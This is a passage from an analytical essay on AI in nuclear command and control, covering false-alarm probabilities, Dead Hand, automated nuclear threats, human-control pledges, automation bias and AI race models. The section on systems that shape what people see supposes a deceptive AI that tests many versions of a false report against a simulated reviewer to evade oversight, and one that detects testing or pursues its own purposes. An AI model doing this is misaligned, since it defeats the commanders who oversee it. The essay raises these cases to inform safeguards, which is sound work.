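In calm times *p* might be one in a million. Ten million such days would contain about 10 attacks and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm means about a 1 percent chance of attack. If a crisis raises *p* to one in a thousand, ten million days would contain about 10,000 attacks and still 1,000 false alarms, so the same alarm means about a 91 percent chance of attack.

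An officer who dismissed every alarm in calm times would be right 99 times in 100, but doing the same in a crisis would be disastrous. Yet a leader who launched at every crisis alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven. The probability of an attack before the alarm sounds, *p*, is also a guess. If frightened leaders put it at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will think an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real when the correct figure is 9 percent.

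Petrov's reasoning also fits this arithmetic. Suppose he had started from the crisis figure of 91 percent, or odds of ten to one in favour of an attack. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while a malfunction could easily show five, the odds become one to ten and the chance of an attack falls to 9 percent. Programmers could give a computer the same rule, but they would have to think of it beforehand, along with the rules for every other strange case. An enemy who learned the rule could also open an attack with five missiles.

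### Why the error rate is uncertain

The calculation assumes that the system's false-alarm rate is known. That is doubtful for machine learning, because these systems are trained on examples and no collection of nuclear attacks exists. As *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, developers would have to use simulated data. A system could learn what a missile looks like from the many real launches in tests and conventional wars, but it would have no such examples of how a nuclear war starts.

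Measuring a warning system's error rates in operation would take too long. If a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, we can be 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* per day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per day would therefore take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm, and a major software update would arguably restart the count. Showing that the system catches 99.9 percent of attacks would take about 3,000 real attacks without a miss. Engineers can simulate that many attacks in an afternoon, but a simulation measures errors only under the conditions its designers thought to include.

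A tenfold error in the estimate makes a large difference.

| False alarms | An alarm in calm times means | An alarm in a crisis means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100,000 | 9% chance of attack | 99% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

In calm times, the leader should doubt the alarm whichever row is correct. In a crisis, the alarm is either almost certainly real or about as likely to be false as real, depending on the row. The false-alarm rate measured in peacetime may also be wrong for a crisis, when both sides are moving forces, firing conventional missiles and jamming each other's sensors. Hackers or a third country might also try to trigger the alarm. False alarms could therefore become more frequent while leaders become more willing to believe them.

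### Decision support and double counting

After a warning, AI could help leaders interpret it and weigh their responses by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data, estimating the rival's intentions and setting out options. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine such data and find connections that analysts might miss.

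Combining sources is valuable because agreement between independent sensors is very strong evidence. If a second system as good as the first also sounded an alarm on a calm day, and their errors were independent, the chance of an attack would rise from 1 percent to 99 percent. But if the second alarm only repeated the first, perhaps because both systems used the same satellite feed, the chance would still be 1 percent. A program that counted a repeated alarm as independent confirmation could therefore report a probable malfunction as a near-certain attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 faced a small version of this problem.

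SIPRI (2025) adds that a recommendation whose basis nobody can see may push a leader towards acting. A president with eight minutes left to decide can't check how a model reached its assessment, and automation bias makes it less likely that anyone will try. A language model might also favour escalation in its advice, a possibility Kenneth Payne of King's College London has examined in simulated nuclear crises.

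The case for using AI here is that recognising a launch faster, say by five minutes, could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz relies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between rapid, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation, which people tend to abandon under pressure. He also points out that tired, angry and badly trained people make deadly mistakes even when no AI is involved. Both points are fair, but the benefit depends on leaders keeping the extra minutes, and a military that can assess a warning faster may plan to respond faster too.

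### Perimeter and automated launch

The best-known attempt to automate part of a launch decision is Perimeter, a Soviet system also called Dead Hand. The Soviet Union wanted to be sure of retaliating even if an American strike killed its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once officials activated the system, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

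Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, it could fire communication rockets that broadcast the launch order to forces in the field. Some form of it may still be active. Perimeter used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and it was semi-autonomous because a person in the bunker still had to act.

Perimeter arguably made the Cold War safer. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate if they were killed had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, since they could wait to see whether anything exploded. But its two conditions, an explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership, were not independent. A single bomb in Moscow, whether from a terrorist group or an accident with a Soviet weapon, might have caused both. The official in the bunker would then have had launch authority with very little information and nobody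 to consult.

Machine learning could make such a system more flexible, for instance by letting it respond to a warning instead of waiting for an explosion, but that would remove Perimeter's main safety feature. A system that launched automatically on the hypothetical alarm would start a war by mistake about once every 27 years if it ran continuously. If a government switched it on only for a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental war would be about 0.3 percent, or 3 percent if the false-alarm rate were ten times higher.

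Governments could also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, as Russia says it is doing with Poseidon, the underwater drone formerly called Status-6. An uncrewed submarine or bomber could stay out far longer than a crewed one, which might help a country with few weapons keep some of them safe. The United States considered whether its B-21 bomber needed a crew. In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he planned on one because he liked "the man in the loop", particularly on nuclear missions.

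### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could make nuclear war more likely without being connected to any nuclear weapon. A rival that uses AI to track submarines and mobile missile launchers weakens a country's trust in its second-strike capability. The country may respond with a posture that leaves less time for thought. Under launch on warning, it would fire while the enemy's missiles were still in the air, to avoid losing its own on the ground. Under pre-delegation, its leaders would authorize subordinates in advance to launch, in case an attack killed the leaders first. Either policy would make a false alarm more dangerous, whether or not AI produced it.

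A small arsenal is much more vulnerable to a disarming strike than a large one. Suppose an attacker can find and destroy each mobile launcher with a probability of 95 percent, which is an extremely generous assumption. Against 100 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is about 0.6 percent, and on average five would survive. Against 20 launchers, the chance is 36 percent. The leaders of the smaller power would therefore have good reason to worry about a technology that the larger power could ignore. This calculation assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. If a country hides all its launchers according to one pattern, the attacker's software might find all of them or none, depending on whether it has learned that pattern.

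Research on such tracking is under way. Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research programme, sought to collect ocean data and use reinforcement learning to track targets better than people can.

Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, which SIPRI calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. In a conventional war, one side might use AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite, hoping to blind the enemy's conventional forces. If that satellite also warned of nuclear attack, the enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Posen described the same danger with submarines in the 1980s, and better cyberweapons would give commanders more ways to cause it.

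### Horowitz's second-strike thesis

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz predicts that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed.

Engineers designing a warning system have to trade false alarms against missed attacks. Suppose they make a hypothetical alarm stricter, so that it sounds falsely on only 1 day in 100,000 but misses 1 attack in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. An alarm during a crisis would then have a 99 percent chance of being real. A country with submarines safely at sea can accept this trade because it could still retaliate after an attack it missed. A country that expects to lose everything in the first strike would prefer a more sensitive alarm, and might even want a machine that launches on its own.

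Horowitz sees some support for his thesis in the attitudes of the two largest nuclear powers. American officials trust their forces and have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions, while Russia, which regards its conventional forces as weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines. He also expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation. Autocratic rulers might also favor automation because it would remove the risk that officers who secretly oppose the regime will disobey an order to launch.

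He also gives reasons to think that other analysts have exaggerated the danger. Militaries test critical systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has already slowed its adoption by the American armed forces. Nuclear war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat, so faster conventional warfare would not necessarily upset them. Submarines are also unlikely to become easy to track soon. A drone that follows a submarine must be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but small craft carry little power, and underwater communication is difficult. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a huge number of sensors, along with better batteries and smaller electronics.

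Horowitz thinks nuclear risks from AI are greatest while the technology is new, when people may trust it more than it deserves. Accidents and disappointment can then produce a trust gap, in which people reject systems that have become good enough. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, kept muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. Trust matches performance only later. A trust gap could be harmful if it stopped a military from using software that would have recognised a false alarm, though Horowitz says a little excess doubt might be healthy in missile warning.

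The thesis is plausible, but Horowitz himself says there is too little evidence to test it. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that countries keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. These two states have the largest arsenals and some of the best-hidden submarines, so they keep warheads on high alert despite having a secure second strike. China has a far smaller arsenal and is thought to store most of its warheads away from their missiles. Alert levels are a different matter from AI, and Cold War habits probably explain much of the pattern. Still, if confidence in retaliation has not led Russia and the United States to give up high alert, it may not make them cautious about AI either.

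The pace of AI is another weak point in Horowitz's argument. He grants that tracking would become a greater risk if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey whose average respondent thought AI would need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but it took less than ten. Batteries have changed far more slowly than AI, and the physics of underwater sound is fixed, so he may still be right to doubt that submarines can be tracked. His doubts about finding mobile launchers on land seem less secure, because drones and satellites can already observe and communicate there.

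### Automated nuclear threats

A state with a secure second strike might still automate its launch decision to get away with aggression. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) imagine that Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear war if NATO intervenes. This threat is hard to believe because NATO could retaliate, so carrying it out would be close to suicide. But a computer would launch even if launching were irrational. Automating the launch would therefore show resolve, much as the autonomous settings did in RAND's wargame.

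*Delegating Destruction* reports three survey experiments in which British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm that he has turned the system on.

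The first experiment involved 800 members of the public in September 2023. Another, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, used milder wording and no longer told participants that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom saw both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
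|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 percent to 20 percent when he automated the threat, but between 42 and 47 percent supported using force in each version. Automation also seemed to provoke little backlash against Russia, as participants did not see it as significantly more threatening and were no more supportive of military spending or of keeping Britain's nuclear weapons.

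The August article says that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The theory is that people back down because they find the threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to back down without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or thought that voters would forgive a retreat from something so unprecedented. The experiment did not test either explanation. MPs who saw both versions could also compare them directly, which may have made automation stand out more than it would in a real crisis.

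The scenario also removes the aggressor's hardest problem, proving that the system is on. A leader who wants to frighten NATO has strong reasons to claim he has activated such a system and to secretly keep an off switch. In the scenario, intelligence agencies confirm his claim, so the experiment tests a nearly ideal version of the threat. It shows that leaders could be tempted to make such a threat, but not that any government would act on that temptation. Schwartz and Horowitz strongly oppose building such systems.

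Here a leader deliberately gives up control because the loss is useful in bargaining, whereas in the misalignment argument people lose control of AI against their will. Even a simple machine that does exactly what its owner intended can leave people unable to stop a nuclear launch. Better alignment would not prevent this and might make the threat more credible.

The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own automated "dead hand", because faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time to respond. Their worry about time is reasonable, but the United States can already retaliate from submarines at sea without having to decide within minutes, as long as somebody with the authority to order it survives.

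### Where adoption stands

Kristensen and Korda say AI clearly contributes to many NC3 systems now. They report an assumption that it is used mainly to predict maintenance needs, run training simulators and monitor forces routinely, and that it has no major role in launch authority, targeting or crisis decisions. This remains an assumption because governments keep these systems secret and are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

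*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including the use of AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattacks. SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed unreliable output among the factors that could slow adoption. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

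The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gives a more worrying picture in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). It argues that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. Its examples come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they are weak evidence about nuclear systems. Still, both accounts could be true, because a launch system could contain no AI while the president's intelligence briefing depended on it heavily. The report on the Chinese ship showed how quickly a chatbot's error can spread through ordinary intelligence channels.

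The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to hold fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether anyone could use nuclear weapons by accident, through miscalculation or without authority. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, when reviewers could largely assume that systems behaved as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement was central to decisions. AI weakens all three assumptions. It also creates an expertise problem, because the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and nuclear operators often do not understand the models.

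A review seems more useful than a general promise of human control because it could trace where a president's information comes from and find two warnings that share a source. But it would need access to commercial models that change every few months, and each state would be reviewing itself in secret. Reviewers would also have to ask whether a model that can detect a test behaves the same way outside it. Oko could not detect tests, so its fault would have appeared in any test with the sun at the right angle.

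## Human judgment as the standard remedy

A fail-safe review is a demanding way to keep AI from starting a nuclear war, and governments have mostly preferred the simpler promise that a person will stay in control. The best-known version is a human in the loop, which means a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Part of its appeal is that nobody has to agree on how AI fails, because in theory the person catches the mistake whether it comes from a bad sensor, a hacker or an objective the designers never intended.

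### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a drone spots what may be an enemy radar. If its operator is in the loop, the drone sends her a picture and waits for her approval. If she is on the loop, the drone attacks unless she stops it. If she is out of the loop, it attacks no matter what she does. The difference between being in and on the loop matters most when she doesn't respond, perhaps because she is distracted or because jamming has cut the radio link, since the drone will then attack if she is on the loop but not if she is in it.

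The Pentagon instead classifies weapons by who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own, though an operator may supervise it and be able to intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches semi-autonomous weapons only roughly with a human in the loop, because the operator may select a whole group of targets. For example, she might approve an attack on a formation of tanks that an aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time a drone swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may still find and attack them individually.

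The same hardware can also fall into different categories. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. A military could change that practice without altering the drone's appearance, so a rival could not easily tell whether it had done so.

### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

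Directive 3000.09 has set American policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, so a commander could arguably meet this standard by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clarify it.

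The directive is stricter about procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it cannot. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, and operators need a clear way to switch functions off.

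The most important exemption from this senior review covers supervised defences that protect bases and crewed ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. As of 2019, no weapon had needed to go through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite imposed no major new limits.

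The directive's scope leaves a larger gap, because it excludes cyber capabilities and software outside weapon systems. It would therefore not have covered the chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. That would bring at least some of the software that people use to choose targets under the directive.

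On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring a new review every year. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the military should field steerable, controllable AI systems with clear lines of accountability. The memorandum also requires the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that it reversed several of Joe Biden's oversight requirements. The 90 days ended in early September. Outsiders would struggle to judge the effect of any new wording, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews.

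### The nuclear pledges

Nuclear-armed states have made promises that sound alike but cover different things. The wording of the promises below comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Commitment | What people must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Nuclear weapons, through "human political control" at all times | Any use of AI below the political level |
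| Joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and how much a person must do |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop", for starting or ending nuclear use | The same questions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, analysis and advice |
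| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | The information behind those decisions |

The word "informing" in the 2022 pledges makes a large difference. A president who ordered a launch after reading a briefing written entirely by AI would comply with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision. It is less clear whether she would comply with the 2022 pledges. They might require an analyst to check the briefing first, but no agreed definition settles whether a quick read would be enough.

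The Trump administration repeated the American pledge in May 2026, including the part about informing the president. Two months earlier, the commander of US nuclear forces had called AI and machine learning "integral" to his command's mission of analysing vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The two statements are compatible if people check what the software produces, but neither explains how they do this.

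All five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises have now endorsed human control in some form, as have India and Pakistan, leaving only North Korea and Israel. But Russia opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. This objection is correct, though it also suits Russia's interests. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) likewise found that the key terms and many national positions remained unclear.

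According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sixty countries have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI. The declaration calls for training that helps personnel avoid automation bias, and for the ability to shut down systems that misbehave. An early version included the nuclear pledge, but the final one dropped it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. Neither text is binding or gives anyone the power to inspect a nuclear command system.

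### How well people catch machine errors

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that flagged important events. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. Both groups had accurate gauges, so the aided students had all the information the others had.

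In the best-known test in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could then change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

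People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to taking its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course might make them worse at catching errors. But Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign knowledge of AI, so a related factor, such as education, might explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public who had nothing to lose by guessing wrong.

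In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested how people reason with a chatbot. They gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In the first of three experiments, access to an accurate chatbot raised people's scores by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, while access to a faulty one lowered them by 15. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong. Faulty advice still hurt people's scores in later experiments that added time pressure, or payment and feedback for each answer.

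People can still be useful as a check. In the 1999 study, the aided students caught most of the events their computer missed. But a check that misses two errors in five is a poor last defence when one error could start a war. Soldiers might do better or worse than students, and armed forces could measure this by inserting false recommendations into exercises and counting how many their officers reject.

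### Making the rule testable

Analysts increasingly want governments to adopt verifiable requirements. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee had already tried to do something similar for American weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June, that spells out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would involve. Systems would have to:

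- let people supervise them and intervene or stop them
- include fail-safes that allow manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

An inspector can order a system to stop, time how long it takes, and ask to see its records after a bad strike, but she cannot measure whether human judgment is appropriate. The bill would establish a repository for failures and near misses, similar to the accident reporting that Arnold and Toner wanted. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

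The proposal has practical weaknesses. It does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although a separate bill would. The Pentagon office that would evaluate the weapons would lose two-thirds of its budget under a proposed cut. The House version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. Liang considered final passage uncertain.

Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A watch officer can get tired or defer to a machine's confident output, and a firebreak avoids both problems. But programmers would have to decide in advance which actions to block, and a rival's leaders may not know their own threshold for escalation until someone crosses it.

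An agreement would also need a way for each side to check the other's systems without learning how to defeat them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announced a project in November to look for measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. According to the paper, there is more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear issues. But as of July, the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put human control into practice.

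### Too little time to judge

A person who has to approve an attack needs time to think about it. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to judge each target, so she can handle 120 an hour. If 40 drones each send her a target every ten minutes, she will receive 240 requests an hour. She can leave half of them waiting or spend only 15 seconds on each. A human is in the loop either way, but 15 seconds is too short for her to judge a target properly.

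Armed forces already accept that people are sometimes too slow, which is why Directive 3000.09 exempts automatic missile defences from senior review. That exemption is reasonable when waiting would let a missile hit a crowded ship. An exemption for attacks is harder to defend, because waiting usually does less harm. Commanders can also reduce the problem by assigning fewer drones to each officer, though a military that expects its rival to assign more will be reluctant to do so.

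More time would help with nuclear decisions too. A group of Nobel laureates has asked nuclear-armed states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a podcast newsletter. To gain that time, leaders would have to give up launch on warning, which is easier for a country that trusts its second-strike forces.

### Overtrust and shared information

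Even with plenty of time, an officer needs something to check the machine's answer against. Without it, she can judge whether the answer seems plausible but can't find out whether it is true. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such check.

Better AI does not necessarily solve this, because people check less carefully when a machine is usually right. In an invented example, an early system is wrong in 1 case in 100, and wary officers catch 95 percent of its errors. Its successor is wrong in only 1 case in 1,000, but the officers have come to trust it and catch only half. The share of errors that gets through is

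1/100 × 5% = 1/2,000 for the early system, and

1/1,000 × 50% = 1/2,000 for its successor.

The machine has become ten times more reliable, but its officers have become less vigilant, so the two together are no safer than before. A government that tested only the machine would think it had reduced the risk tenfold. A large enough improvement in the machine would have outweighed any loss of vigilance.

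The Nobel laureates also recommend a two-person rule, under which at least two people would take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects well against a reckless or confused leader, but much less against a false warning if both people are looking at the same screen. The second person would help more if she had her own sources, or at least a duty to look for evidence that the machine was wrong.

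### Systems that shape what people see

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks the greatest nuclear danger from AI may lie outside launch authority. He warns that AI may shape what commanders believe, speed up their decisions and increasingly act on their behalf (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). Even an honest system shapes what commanders believe, because a program that summarises 10,000 intelligence reports on one page has to leave almost everything out. A commander cannot question a report she doesn't know exists, or consider the best military option if it is missing from the list she is given.

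If the software omits reports by accident, a careful staff could sample the discarded ones to see what it missed. A deceptive system would be much harder to check, because it would choose the errors its reviewers were least likely to notice.

Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten false reports. If a system made one false report by accident, the chance of its getting through would be 10 percent. Now suppose the system wants a false report to succeed, and can privately try 20 versions on an accurate simulation of the reviewer before submitting one. The chance that at least one version would pass is

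1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Adding an equally good, fully independent reviewer would cut this chance to 18 percent, but it would return to 87 percent if the system could try 200 versions instead of 20. The calculation overstates the system's chances because it assumes that the simulation is perfect and that versions succeed or fail independently. A reviewer with her own satellite picture might reject all 200 for the same reason. Still, the calculation shows why reviewers' catch rate on honest mistakes may be a poor guide to their catch rate on deliberate ones.

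A far more capable system might not need to lie. It could recommend moving a fleet and give an argument that would take a team of experts a month to check, when the admiral has to decide by evening. If the system's past advice has been excellent, rejecting it may look irresponsible, and she would have no way to tell whether the plan also served some purpose of the system's own, so her approval would be mostly a formality.

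Directive 3000.09 requires some precautions that would be useful here, such as testing for unexpected behaviour and a way to deactivate the system. However, its list of possible causes of failure includes coding errors, jamming and enemy hacking, but not a system that works against its operators. None of the nuclear pledges mentions that possibility either. Testing may not expose such a system if it can tell when it is being tested. Limiting what the system can reach, as Shah and colleagues propose, would probably help more than having people approve its recommendations one at a time.

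### The case for requiring a human anyway

Defenders of the rule can accept much of this and still want a person in the loop. Without the rule, a government that comes to trust its warning software might remove the officers who watch it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises this danger, since nobody would then be there to judge an alarm false, as Petrov did. An officer who catches only half of all errors is still better than no officer, provided that everyone else doesn't stop checking because she is there.

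Requiring a human's approval also slows escalation, even if she approves nearly everything. In the earlier feedback model, adding a five-minute delay on one side stretched a 13-second escalation to about an hour. During that hour, her superiors could learn what was happening and order her to stop, or telephone the other side. The delay helps even if her judgment is no better than the machine's, and even if the system is misaligned, as long as it cannot act without her or talk her into hurrying.

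The rule also assigns responsibility to people. If a person must approve every attack, a government cannot easily tell its rival that nobody ordered one, so leaders have more reason to keep their forces under control. Russia and the US Senate committee both insist that humans bear responsibility for the use of force.

Responsibility can fall on the wrong person, though. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a machine they could barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A captain who may face a court martial for a wrongful attack has a strong incentive to look for a second source, but that incentive will do little good if she has 15 seconds and the same system supplies every source she can consult.

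## Why rivals may cut safety testing

An officer with 15 seconds to approve an attack depends heavily on the testing the system went through beforehand. Security analysts and alignment researchers both fear that rivals will cut this testing short. Each rival might prefer to test thoroughly but fears that the other will field a system first, so both hurry. Analysts and researchers probably agree on this race to the bottom more than on any other point.

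### The security version

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made part of the argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). The United States pursues better technology than its rivals partly to deter them from attacking, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly, often to countries that spend less on safety, and one country's accident with a virus or an AI system can hurt all the others. Danzig therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of losing control. He uses that phrase more broadly than alignment researchers do, to cover accidents, sabotage and unexpected effects of complex systems.

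Danzig's summary explains why one country's carelessness endangers others, and rivalry may be what makes countries careless. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denied that there was an AI arms race in the usual sense, but argued that competition could still lead states to cut testing. By one standard definition, military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, whereas the Pentagon's AI research in 2020 cost about $5 billion, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Even without such spending, a state that suspects a rival is about to field a new AI system may skip tests to field its own first, which gives the rival more reason to do the same. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper for CNAS adds that the pressure to skip tests has historically been highest just before and during wars.

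### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The alignment version is older. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first.
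- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Take two teams with µ and *e* both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and winning is worth *s* to it. However, it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. The cut is therefore worthwhile as long as *s* is above one half. Both teams keep cutting until they reach that level, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. For *n* teams the result is

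*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), nobody knows | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, everyone knows | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer in their model, so they suggest building trust and merging projects. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When the leading team can see that another is close behind, it cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing has less reason to do so. However, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak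 team rarely beats several others.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe of anyone who thinks the disaster would kill them too. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that a careless team may cause a disaster. It helps show what makes a race worse, but not how dangerous any real race is.

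### A testing game

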